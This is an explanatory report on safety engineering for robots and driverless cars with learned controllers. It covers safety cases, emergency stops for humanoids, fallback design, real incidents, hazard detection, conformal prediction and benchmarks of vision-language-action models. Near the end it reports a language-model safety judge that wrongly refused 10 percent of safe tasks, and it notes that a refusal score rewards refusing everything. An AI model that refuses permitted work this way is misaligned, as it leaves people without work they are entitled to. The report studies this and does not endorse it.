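Several driverless vehicle companies have published outlines of their safety cases. Uber's self-driving unit released a framework in 2020, and Aurora, which bought that unit, released its own in 2021. Waymo described its approach in 2023. Outsiders can use these documents to check which topics a company considers and which it leaves out. But they generally cannot see the test results, thresholds or internal reviewers' objections, so they cannot judge whether the safety argument succeeds.

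According to UL Solutions, companies can use UL 4600 for self-assessment as well as certification, so a customer who sees a reference to the standard still has to ask who did the assessment and how much evidence they saw.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows that more openness is possible. It presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The method produces 34 pieces of documentation, and anyone can examine the requirements, data and argument together. But SMIRK is a research demonstrator that runs in a simulator, and a company with competitors and possible lawsuits has much stronger reasons to keep its evidence private.

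### The Nimrod safety case

Critics object that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a robot is safe has more reason to collect successful tests than to look for conditions in which the robot would hit someone.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the previous year.

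Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which the UK government published as *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that the safety case, which had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, was full of errors and missed the key dangers, according to passages in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to extracts from the review in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

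The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that the system is safe and little time making it safe. A developer of learned controllers could easily do the same. Months of successful demonstrations can persuade a team that its robot is already safe, so that it treats the safety case as a form to complete before launch.

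Safety engineers disagree about whether confirmation bias explains the wrong conclusions people draw from safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one contributor accepts that people may wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often when they rely on safety cases than when they follow a list of specific precautions. But he doubts that confirmation bias, in the term's original sense, explains the difference. He adds that a system can be acceptably safe even if the argument for its safety has many gaps. A bad safety case therefore leaves the risk unknown, which is a good reason to delay a launch but does not prove that the machine is dangerous.

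Supporters reply that developers should put the case against safety in writing too. In the warehouse example, a reviewer might challenge the sensing claim by pointing out that a wide box could hide the worker carrying it from the scanner. The developers would have to test this, add a second scanner or exclude such boxes from the robot's area. Otherwise, the objection would stay in the safety case for the person who authorises the launch to read. Safety engineers call such objections defeaters, and a reviewer can earn credit for finding them rather than for approving the document.

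Supporters also want the reviewers to be independent of the team that built the machine. But formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and the review criticised its work too. Reviewers need access to the raw evidence, enough time to study it and the power to delay a launch.

Lists of specific precautions are a weaker alternative to safety cases for learned controllers than for older machines, because committees have not yet agreed what the lists should contain. This does not show that safety cases work, and *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper from York, examines what evidence there is that they do. A direct test would compare similar machines developed with and without safety cases, but serious accidents are so rare that the comparison could take many years.

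## Is there always a safe state to fall back to?

The safety case for the warehouse robot relies on one manoeuvre, braking when someone gets too close, because the robot is no longer a threat once it has stopped. Most machinery standards also rely on stopping being safe. So does supervision, because a backup controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. But stopping can itself hurt people if a robot has to balance or a car is in traffic.

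### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system cuts power to the motors immediately | Off | Emergency stop on a conveyor |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a standstill, then the system cuts power | Off | Emergency stop on a fast robot arm |
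| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a standstill and hold it there | On | Pause while a worker loads a part |

A Category 0 stop is the easiest to certify because very few parts have to work. Two heavy-duty switches in series are enough, since either one can cut the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) cites a Siemens reference design in which such a pair has a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The rate for the whole emergency stop, including the button and the safety controller, is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which comfortably meets SIL 3.

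The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the machine always ends up without power. This suits an arm bolted to the floor, which stays where it is without energy or computation, but a humanoid falls over when it loses power.

### The physics of a fall

A standing humanoid behaves roughly like a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the foot. While the tilt θ is small, it follows

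d²θ/dt² = (g/h)θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the centre of mass. The tilt soon grows in proportion to e^(t/τ), with τ = √(h/g). For a centre of mass at 0.9 m, τ is 0.3 s, so the tilt grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 s. A robot that loses control at rest with a tilt of 2° reaches about 7° after 0.6 s and 20° after 0.9 s.

A 60 kg humanoid robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 m releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 530 joules, nearly eight times the kinetic energy of the same robot walking at 1.5 m/s. Cutting the power to prevent a bump could therefore make the robot fall and cause a much harder blow. These figures are realistic, since current humanoids average 163 cm and 66 kg according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by an IEEE study group. The report warns that a humanoid could fall on a pet, a toddler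 or an elderly person and trap them. It also advises engineers to assume that a locked pose is unstable, so locking the joints doesn't solve the problem.

A walking robot can't just freeze either. To stop, it has to place a foot at the capture point, which is ahead of its centre of mass by about τ times its speed. If τ is 0.3 s, that point is 0.3 m ahead at 1 m/s and 0.9 m ahead at 3 m/s, which is probably out of reach. Delay makes the step longer. If a robot moving at 1 m/s is directly above its standing foot and waits 0.15 s before stepping, it has to reach 0.5 m instead of 0.3 m.

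Ding and colleagues argue that safety distances must allow for the stop command arriving while the robot is on one leg. They also point out that stopping too abruptly can topple the robot.

### When balance becomes a safety function

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built conventional safety equipment around a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, which moved cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone crosses a light curtain, a safety controller sends a wireless stop message, and the robot's own software brings it to a balanced stand. Engineers can calculate failure rates for the equipment up to and including the safety controller. After that, the stop depends on an ordinary onboard computer and a proprietary balance controller with no established failure rate, so the complete safety function has no established failure rate either.

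Stopping is also slow. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 s to stop, and detection and communication bring the worst case to about 1.1 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers nearly 1.8 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The light curtain would have to be even further away if the robot could be walking towards it.

In all twelve trials in which the wireless link was interrupted, the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 s. But twelve successes rule out only failure rates above about 22 percent.

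Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to category 1, but it seems closer to category 2 because the robot needs power for as long as it stands. If so, the standard doesn't allow the most natural emergency stop for a humanoid.

Prather and Keller conclude that the actions a robot takes to keep its balance are part of the safety system. If the balance controller is a trained network, it therefore belongs at usage level A1 in TR 5469, which covers AI that performs a safety function and acts automatically. The manufacturer then cannot treat the network as untrusted and certify only the equipment around it.

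Prather and Keller add that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall without any component failing, for example when someone pushes it too hard. They recommend an analysis like the one in ISO 21448 for cars.

### Proposals for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is the draft standard for balancing robots in industry. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the standard's working group has more than 120 experts from 17 countries. The group defined the scope by balance rather than shape because its members could not easily agree on what counts as a humanoid. ISO's public summary of the draft doesn't describe the protective measures.

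The IEEE report discusses measures in more detail, though it is a study and not a standard. One measure is a keep-out zone around the robot, for which Prather and Keller suggest, as an example, a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction it is moving. When someone enters the zone, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays almost motionless, in a posture from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. For a robot of average height, the zone would be about 3.3 m across. This is feasible in a warehouse aisle with little traffic, but it would make it very hard for the robot to hand anyone a tool.

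Another measure is fall prediction. Most stability metrics describe only the present moment, so Prather and Keller want metrics that predict whether a planned movement will stay stable. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a fall predictor with a learned protective fall and tests them on a real G1. The predictor gives more than 0.4 s of warning, with false alarms below 0.1 percent. This is enough time to switch controllers but hardly enough for a bystander to get out of the way. The protective fall is meant to reduce damage to the robot, so it may not be the safest fall for people. It also can't handle stairs or ledges.

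The robot could also lower itself before it falls. Nathan Bivans, technology chief of the safety-equipment company FORT Robotics, points out in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that an immediate power cut prevents a controlled descent. If the robot first kneels and lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 m, a fall releases about 235 joules instead of 530. Prather and Keller also mention soft contact surfaces, airbags and overhead gantries that could hold the robot up in hazardous areas.

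### Deciding whether to stop or fall

A robot with several fallbacks must choose one within a fraction of a second. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to bring a humanoid to a standing stop, along with two networks that estimate whether it can still do so. One network estimates the probability of a successful stop from the outcomes of simulated attempts. The other approximates a Hamilton-Jacobi calculation of whether the robot can come to rest before it falls. The robot attempts the stop only if both networks have indicated that it is feasible over several recent control steps. Otherwise it damps its joints and goes down.

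The stop controller needs no information about the robot's task, so a manufacturer could retrain the task controller without retraining the stop controller. In simulation, the stop controller succeeded from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states, which came from recordings of human movement and had not been used in training. Success stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 m/s, and the limit for recovery was around 2 to 3 m/s.

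These were difficult starting states, so ordinary walking should produce fewer failures. Still, if a robot had to stop once an hour and fell in 3.6 percent of those stops, it would fall about once every 28 hours. To show that it fell less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about 3 million stops without a fall.

The decision rule wrongly approved 3.9 percent of the stops that would fail, and 99.78 percent of the stops it approved would succeed. If both figures come from the same trials, the rule must have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. The robot would therefore avoid most failed stops, but it would go down in many cases where it could have stayed standing.

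### Minimal risk condition

Engineers of driverless cars avoid claiming that a stopped car is safe. SAE International's terminology standard, J3016, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The car might stop in a parking space, on the hard shoulder or, if nothing better is available, in its current lane. The right choice depends on what is around the car, and the car may have to choose when its perception has gone wrong.

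This happened to a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in the dragging case mentioned at the start. Another car had struck a woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi hit her and stopped, but it classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), a distance Cruise also gives, and severely injured her.

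A GM Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and been wrong about its own position (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused trouble in the same city by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that these requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars blocked intersections while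 they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

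SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at least one emergency crew waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative.

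The trouble came from many cars needing help at once, since one car waiting at a dark signal is only a minor nuisance. If 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

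Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for help less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would do less if the mobile network failed and the cars couldn't reach the remote workers.

### Designing for operation after a fault

Fail-operational design lets a machine keep operating after a fault rather than collapse or block the road. Designers usually plan a series of fallbacks, so the machine can use the best one its remaining parts allow.

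| Fallback | Car | Humanoid | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with limits | Drive slowly to a depot | Put down the load and walk slowly | Almost everything |
| Find a better place | Pull over clear of traffic | Step away from people and stand | Perception, plus steering and brakes or balance |
| Stop here | Stop in lane with hazard lights on | Kneel or sit down | Brakes, or leg motors and balance |
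| Last resort | Apply the emergency brake | Fall away from people with damped joints | One brake circuit, or joint damping and a sense of where people are |

The lower fallbacks generally need fewer working parts but leave more risk. Each additional level gives the designers more to prove. With four levels there are six possible downgrades, and the designers have to show that each is safe at any speed or in any posture in which it might happen. They also need evidence that the machine correctly detects which level it can still carry out.

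**A reserve power supply** need not be heavy. If a humanoid draws 500 watts while it kneels down over five seconds, it needs only 0.7 watt-hours of reserve energy. Suppose the main and reserve supplies each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both happening within ten seconds of each other is less than one in a trillion per hour. But if one failure in ten affects both supplies, the robot loses all power about once in a million hours. Ding and colleagues cite the same 10 percent allowance for common-cause failures in the Siemens design. Most of the proof therefore concerns the wiring, connectors and heat that the two supplies share. The reserve also needs regular tests, because a dead battery is easy to overlook.

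**Duplicated computing** means adding a second computer, which uses more battery power. The second computer must take over quickly, because a delay of 0.1 s lets a falling robot's tilt grow by about 40 percent. It also needs an up-to-date estimate of the robot's posture. If both computers run the same learned balance controller, the second protects against a broken processor but not against a flaw in the controller. If the second runs a simpler controller, the designers have to show which postures it can recover from.

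If a car's backup brakes are weaker than its main brakes, it must drive more slowly after the main brakes fail. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 56 m. If its backup brakes provide only 3 m/s², it needs 150 m, so it must slow to about 18 m/s to stop within the original distance. A second brake circuit adds parts and maintenance, but engineers can test it by conventional methods. Backups are harder to add to legs, because a spare motor at every joint would add weight that the other motors have to lift. If a humanoid's knee fails, it will probably have to compensate with its remaining joints.

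### How the five approaches cope

Supervision is weakened most when no state is reliably safe, because its safety proof requires a backup controller that can always reach a safe state. A supervisor can still keep a machine in conditions where it has a good fallback, for example by limiting a humanoid robot to speeds at which it can stop. But the supervisor must then keep the robot balanced, which may be too difficult for a small verified program.

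Mathematical proof may help with the narrower task of standing still, though current tools have not yet handled a whole humanoid. For the Cruise car, a proof that the pullover was stable would not have shown that pulling over was safe.

The most promising fallbacks for humanoids, SafeFall and the stop controller, were both trained for safety with reinforcement learning. The evidence mostly concerns whether the robot stays upright or avoids damaging itself, so it doesn't establish how badly a bystander would be hurt.

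Measurements allow a fair comparison of fallbacks only if they cover the right harms. Waymo's crash statistics are strong, but they don't include an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late unless there is also a crash. A safety case can cover this harm, for instance by claiming that remote workers will answer within 30 seconds even if half the fleet calls at once. But that claim will be tested against a city-wide power cut only if someone thinks of that scenario.

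Injury data would settle much of the disagreement. Car operators could record what the car did in every fallback manoeuvre and whether anyone inside or outside it was hurt or delayed. A fleet would need to pull over about 30,000 times without an injury to show that fewer than one pullover in 10,000 causes an injury. Robot makers could trigger each kind of stop at the same point in a stride and measure the forces on a crash-test dummy standing nearby.

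Such tests would also show where to set the threshold for attempting a stop. Long and colleagues require an estimated success probability of at least 90 percent, a threshold they chose by statistical calibration. If the aim is to minimise injuries, that threshold is right only if a failed stop does ten times as much harm as a damped fall. If a failed stop does only twice as much harm, the robot should attempt any stop with a better than even chance of success, and it would fall on purpose far less often.

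## Can the supervisor recognise every hazard?

A safe fallback only helps if the supervisor triggers it in time. The supervisor compares sensor data with limits set by engineers, so it protects people only from hazards that someone has defined and a sensor can detect. It may miss a hazard if the perception software fails to detect an object or mistakes it for something harmless, or if a person moves in a way the software did not predict. It can also miss semantic hazards, which depend on what things are, such as a blanket left on a heater.

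### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle, and later an unknown object and a bicyclist, but it never correctly predicted her path.

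The software predicted each object's path from its label and recent positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It could then assume that a newly labelled bicycle was travelling along its lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. The discarded positions would have shown that the woman was crossing the road.

The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 s before impact. But the software recognised only 1.2 s before impact that a collision was imminent.

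Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining distance would have reduced this to about 20 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and the operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

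The crash happened within the car's operational design domain. Uber allowed tests on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would not engage off a mapped route, but the operator had to judge the weather. None of these conditions covered what people nearby might do. A later count found 66 pedestrians in a day on that stretch of road (a nearby musical event probably raised the number). Yet the software could predict that someone would cross there, away from a crosswalk, only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

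The system reported no faults during the trip, so this is the type of hazard ISO 21448 covers. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Uber, the new version would have begun braking more than 4 s before impact (Fortune, 2019). Uber's engineers had already studied this crash, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

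A supervisor could avoid the labelling problem by braking for any object on a converging path. But it would then brake for drifting plastic bags and clouds of steam, the kind of false alarm Uber was trying to prevent.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Learned perception is least reliable on inputs unlike its training data, so developers try to detect such inputs. One common method records the network's internal activations for the training images. It then measures how far each new image's activations are from the nearest recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The supervisor can then slow the machine down or ask a person for help.

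Developers can also train a detector on the robot's own runs, labelled as successes or failures. The detector in *SAFECAST* (2026) reads the internal state of a VLA model, without changing the model, and estimates at every time step whether the robot will fail. The study focuses on conditions that differ from those in training, where such a detector is most useful but also hardest to trust.

When hazards are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar scenes and 1 percent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 scenes, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and misses 5, but raises 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 12 is genuine, so operators may start to ignore the alarms.

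Unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. A supervisor that checks for unfamiliar scenes may raise an alarm at new wallpaper but not at a toddler beside a kitchen knife, because the training images contained plenty of toddlers and knives.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate a safety margin with a stated probability of being large enough. Suppose a robot predicts where a person's hand will be in half a second. Developers then proceed as follows:

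1. They collect n calibration cases that they did not use in training, and measure the prediction error in each.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the miss rate they will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
3. In service, the robot keeps clear of every point within q of the predicted position.

With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5 percent, q is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 20 cm, the robot keeps 20 cm clear around the predicted position. A new prediction's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than q. This holds even for a poor model, but such a model needs a larger margin.

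A 95 percent guarantee allows the robot to miss one case in twenty. The warehouse fleet from the safety-case example records 20,000 approaches a day, so with one prediction per approach, the person could be outside the margin about 1,000 times a day. Most of these misses would harm no one, but a safety function can't depend on that. To guarantee a miss rate of at most one in a million, the developers need at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so no finite margin can give the guarantee.

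The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 95 percent of people walk and the rest run, the margin could cover 97 percent of the walkers but only 57 percent of the runners and still reach 95 percent overall. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) adjusts the margin to the context, on the grounds that treating different situations as equally uncertain wastes space in easy ones or gives too little protection in dangerous ones.

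The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. A robot can violate it by changing its own behaviour. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the guarantee may fail when new safety margins change the control policy. For example, people may dodge more suddenly once a robot starts passing closer to them, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones.

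Developers can allow for a limited change by widening the margin, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes. If they can show that no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between calibration and service, they can calibrate for 98 percent and still have at least 95 percent in service. But the method does not establish whether 3 points is enough for a particular setting, such as a warehouse in the week before Christmas.

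### Predicting people

A filter that allows for every movement a person could make doesn't need to predict which one they will make, but the area it has to avoid grows quickly. Someone who can walk at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of 8 m² after one second and 32 m² after two. In a corridor 3 m wide, a person in the middle could reach either wall within a second, which leaves the robot no way past, a situation roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

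Predicting how people will move leaves a robot more room than assuming the worst case. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the movement of people's joints and compares the result with the worst-case model in ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective devices around machines. The median volume the robot had to avoid was 7.6 times smaller with prediction, which would make the radius about half as large if both volumes were spheres. The method also met a target of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, while a version that assumed bell-shaped errors did not.

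These results depend on how the researchers set up the test. They assumed that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each operating hour, and they removed all test data in which someone moved faster than ISO 13855 allows for. They also used recorded human motion, so the results may not hold for people who are reacting to a robot.

Predictions are most likely to fail when someone changes their mind. Suppose a worker is walking past the warehouse robot at a distance of 1 m, and the software predicts that she will keep going. If she turns back towards the robot to pick up a dropped glove, she can reach the robot in about 0.6 s, but it needs 0.7 s to stop from full speed.

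A good compromise is to use predictions for planning and worst-case assumptions for the supervisor. The learned controller chooses a route that people probably won't cross. The supervisor considers everywhere a person could reach in the 0.7 s the robot needs to stop, which means a radius of 1.12 m around each person. Wrong predictions then cause extra braking, but safety does not depend on the predictions being right.

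This works less well for road vehicles because they take longer to stop. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph takes almost 3 s to stop, in which time a pedestrian can walk over 4 m. If the car slowed for everyone on the pavement who could step into its path, it would be too slow to be useful in a city. Its supervisor therefore has to assume that most people will stay on the pavement.

### Succeeding and succeeding safely

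Better sensors and motion prediction don't solve the problem of semantic hazards. Sinha and colleagues describe a spectrum from physical to semantic safety, and three 2026 benchmarks test VLA models on different parts of it.

A model can have a high success rate and still often behave unsafely. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on existing simulated tasks and checked the robot's behaviour against eight types of limit, including 200 N of contact force and a 15° tilt for a held object. A limit applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. On a set of tabletop tasks, 15 models succeeded more than 90 percent of the time but broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of each model's successful runs were unsafe.

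Some of these violations are minor, since pushing a nearby object by more than 5 mm counts as one. The simulated scenes also contain no people. Still, the ranking of models changed when the researchers considered safety. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but had a lower safety rate, 72.0 percent compared with 77.4 percent.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can handle hazards missing from their training data. The benchmark has 75 simulated tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. The researchers trained eight VLA models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which excluded the hardest level and the whole semantic-safety group. A run counts as successful only if the robot breaks no safety limit.

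The best model, π₀.₅, succeeded in 78.7 percent of the easiest grasping tasks but only 35.3 percent of the hardest, in which objects lay in unfamiliar orientations. When the robot had to avoid a hand holding an unfamiliar object, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs and collided in 10.0 percent. A conventional motion planner with exact information about the scene succeeded in 87.0 percent and never collided. Perception probably explains part of this gap, but many of the model's failures came from hesitating or reaching for the wrong object.

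To test semantic safety, Cui and colleagues gave two other models pictures paired with dangerous instructions and counted how often they refused. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 percent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain refused 56 and 36 percent, respectively. The score covers only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get 100 percent.

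*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each dangerous task with a safe one that needs almost the same movements. In one pair, the robot hands a baby either a toy or a knife. The benchmark contains 51 risky tasks in seven categories, such as fire, chemicals and damage to property. The researchers trained four VLA models on safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

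The researchers then tested one of the models, π₀, on a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. They also tested a version trained on examples of refusing. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task.

| Task | Safe version | Dangerous version | Safe, after refusal training | Dangerous, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
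| Hand something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Insert something into a socket or slot | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Throw away a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Throw things away, including valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |

Before refusal training, the robot was nearly as likely to complete the dangerous version of a task as the safe one. It did not refuse the dangerous tasks it failed to complete. In simulation, π₀ completed 33 percent of dangerous tasks but reached the point where harm was imminent in 61 percent.

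Refusal training worked very well on these tasks, as SafeVLA's training did on the hazards built into its scenes. But Chen and colleagues generated the refusals from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result doesn't show that the robot would refuse a new kind of hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that looked or sounded alike, such as handing objects to a baby.

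### Filters on vision-language-action models

Two recent filters use control barrier functions to prevent collisions without retraining the VLA model. *VLSA*, from December 2025, uses a vision-language model to identify the single obstacle most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that obstacle in the camera image, and depth sensors locate it in space. The software encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, and the filter keeps the ellipsoids apart. In 1,600 simulated runs on cluttered tabletops, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1 to 68.9 percent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the robot knocked objects into its own path less often.

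*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, September 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The software divides the workspace into small cubes and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. In two dimensions, the solution would look like a rubber sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up everywhere else. Because this function covers every obstacle, nobody has to specify which one matters.

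Wilkinson and colleagues retested both filters on the same tasks with π₀.₅. They gave VLSA the correct obstacle names from the simulator and counted collisions differently, so VLSA's figures differ from the original ones.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π₀.₅ with VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
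| π₀.₅ with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, so both completed tasks safely about equally often. VLPSA sometimes failed because the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. *VLSA* reports a related problem, in which the filter moves the arm into positions rarely covered by the training data, and the model then behaves erratically.

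The safety proofs for both filters assume accurate perception. The proof in *VLSA* assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the software identified the wrong obstacle, misjudged an obstacle's position or underestimated its size. Others involved parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. VLPSA's proof assumes that the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is. VLPSA can't protect an object that no sensor has detected, and it may react too late to one that moves very fast.

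VLPSA also has to let the robot touch some objects. On the real arm, a detector drew boxes around the object to pick up and the place to put it, and the software removed the contents of these boxes from the map. If someone reached into one of these boxes, the software might remove their hand from the map too. The arm worked in a demonstration where a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace, but the demonstration gives no failure rate.

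### A language model as the judge

Even perfect collision avoidance can miss an indirect danger. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot could pull the pitcher off the table without touching it. A filter based on the positions of objects would allow the movement unless someone had modelled the cord and its effect on the pitcher.

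Many researchers therefore want a language model to judge whether an action makes sense in its context. Such models are trained on text that covers hazards like blocked vents and peanut allergies, so nobody has to write a rule for each. The objection is that the supervisor then becomes a learned system too large to verify, and the same objection applies to the decision gate that Kim and colleagues propose.

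Chen and colleagues tested such a judge, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-32B. It assessed each task at the start and about every 20 steps, and could make the robot hold still. Averaged over the seven categories, it recognised 77 percent of hazards. At that rate it would miss about 230 hazards in 1,000, whereas the protective stop in earlier examples fails on one demand in 1,000. The model caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a ring. It also wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe tasks, so a robot that received 50 harmless requests a day would refuse about five.

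The objection is weaker if the judge can only add restrictions. Suppose a conventional filter always prevents collisions, and the judge can forbid further actions but never loosen the filter. The judge's mistakes then cause unnecessary refusals and missed semantic hazards, but they don't affect the collision guarantee. VLSA depends more on its vision-language model, because the filter ignores any obstacle the model does not name.

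Limited testing suggests that enforcing a supervisor's decisions is easier than getting them right. Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, which works out rules from camera images and keeps the robot out of forbidden areas. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

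A judge therefore seems worth adding to a household robot, but a manufacturer should not claim a safety integrity level for the judge. Until judges improve, limiting where the robot works and what it handles is a more reliable protection. For example, a robot that only folds laundry in a room without heaters or children faces far fewer semantic hazards, though it is much less useful.

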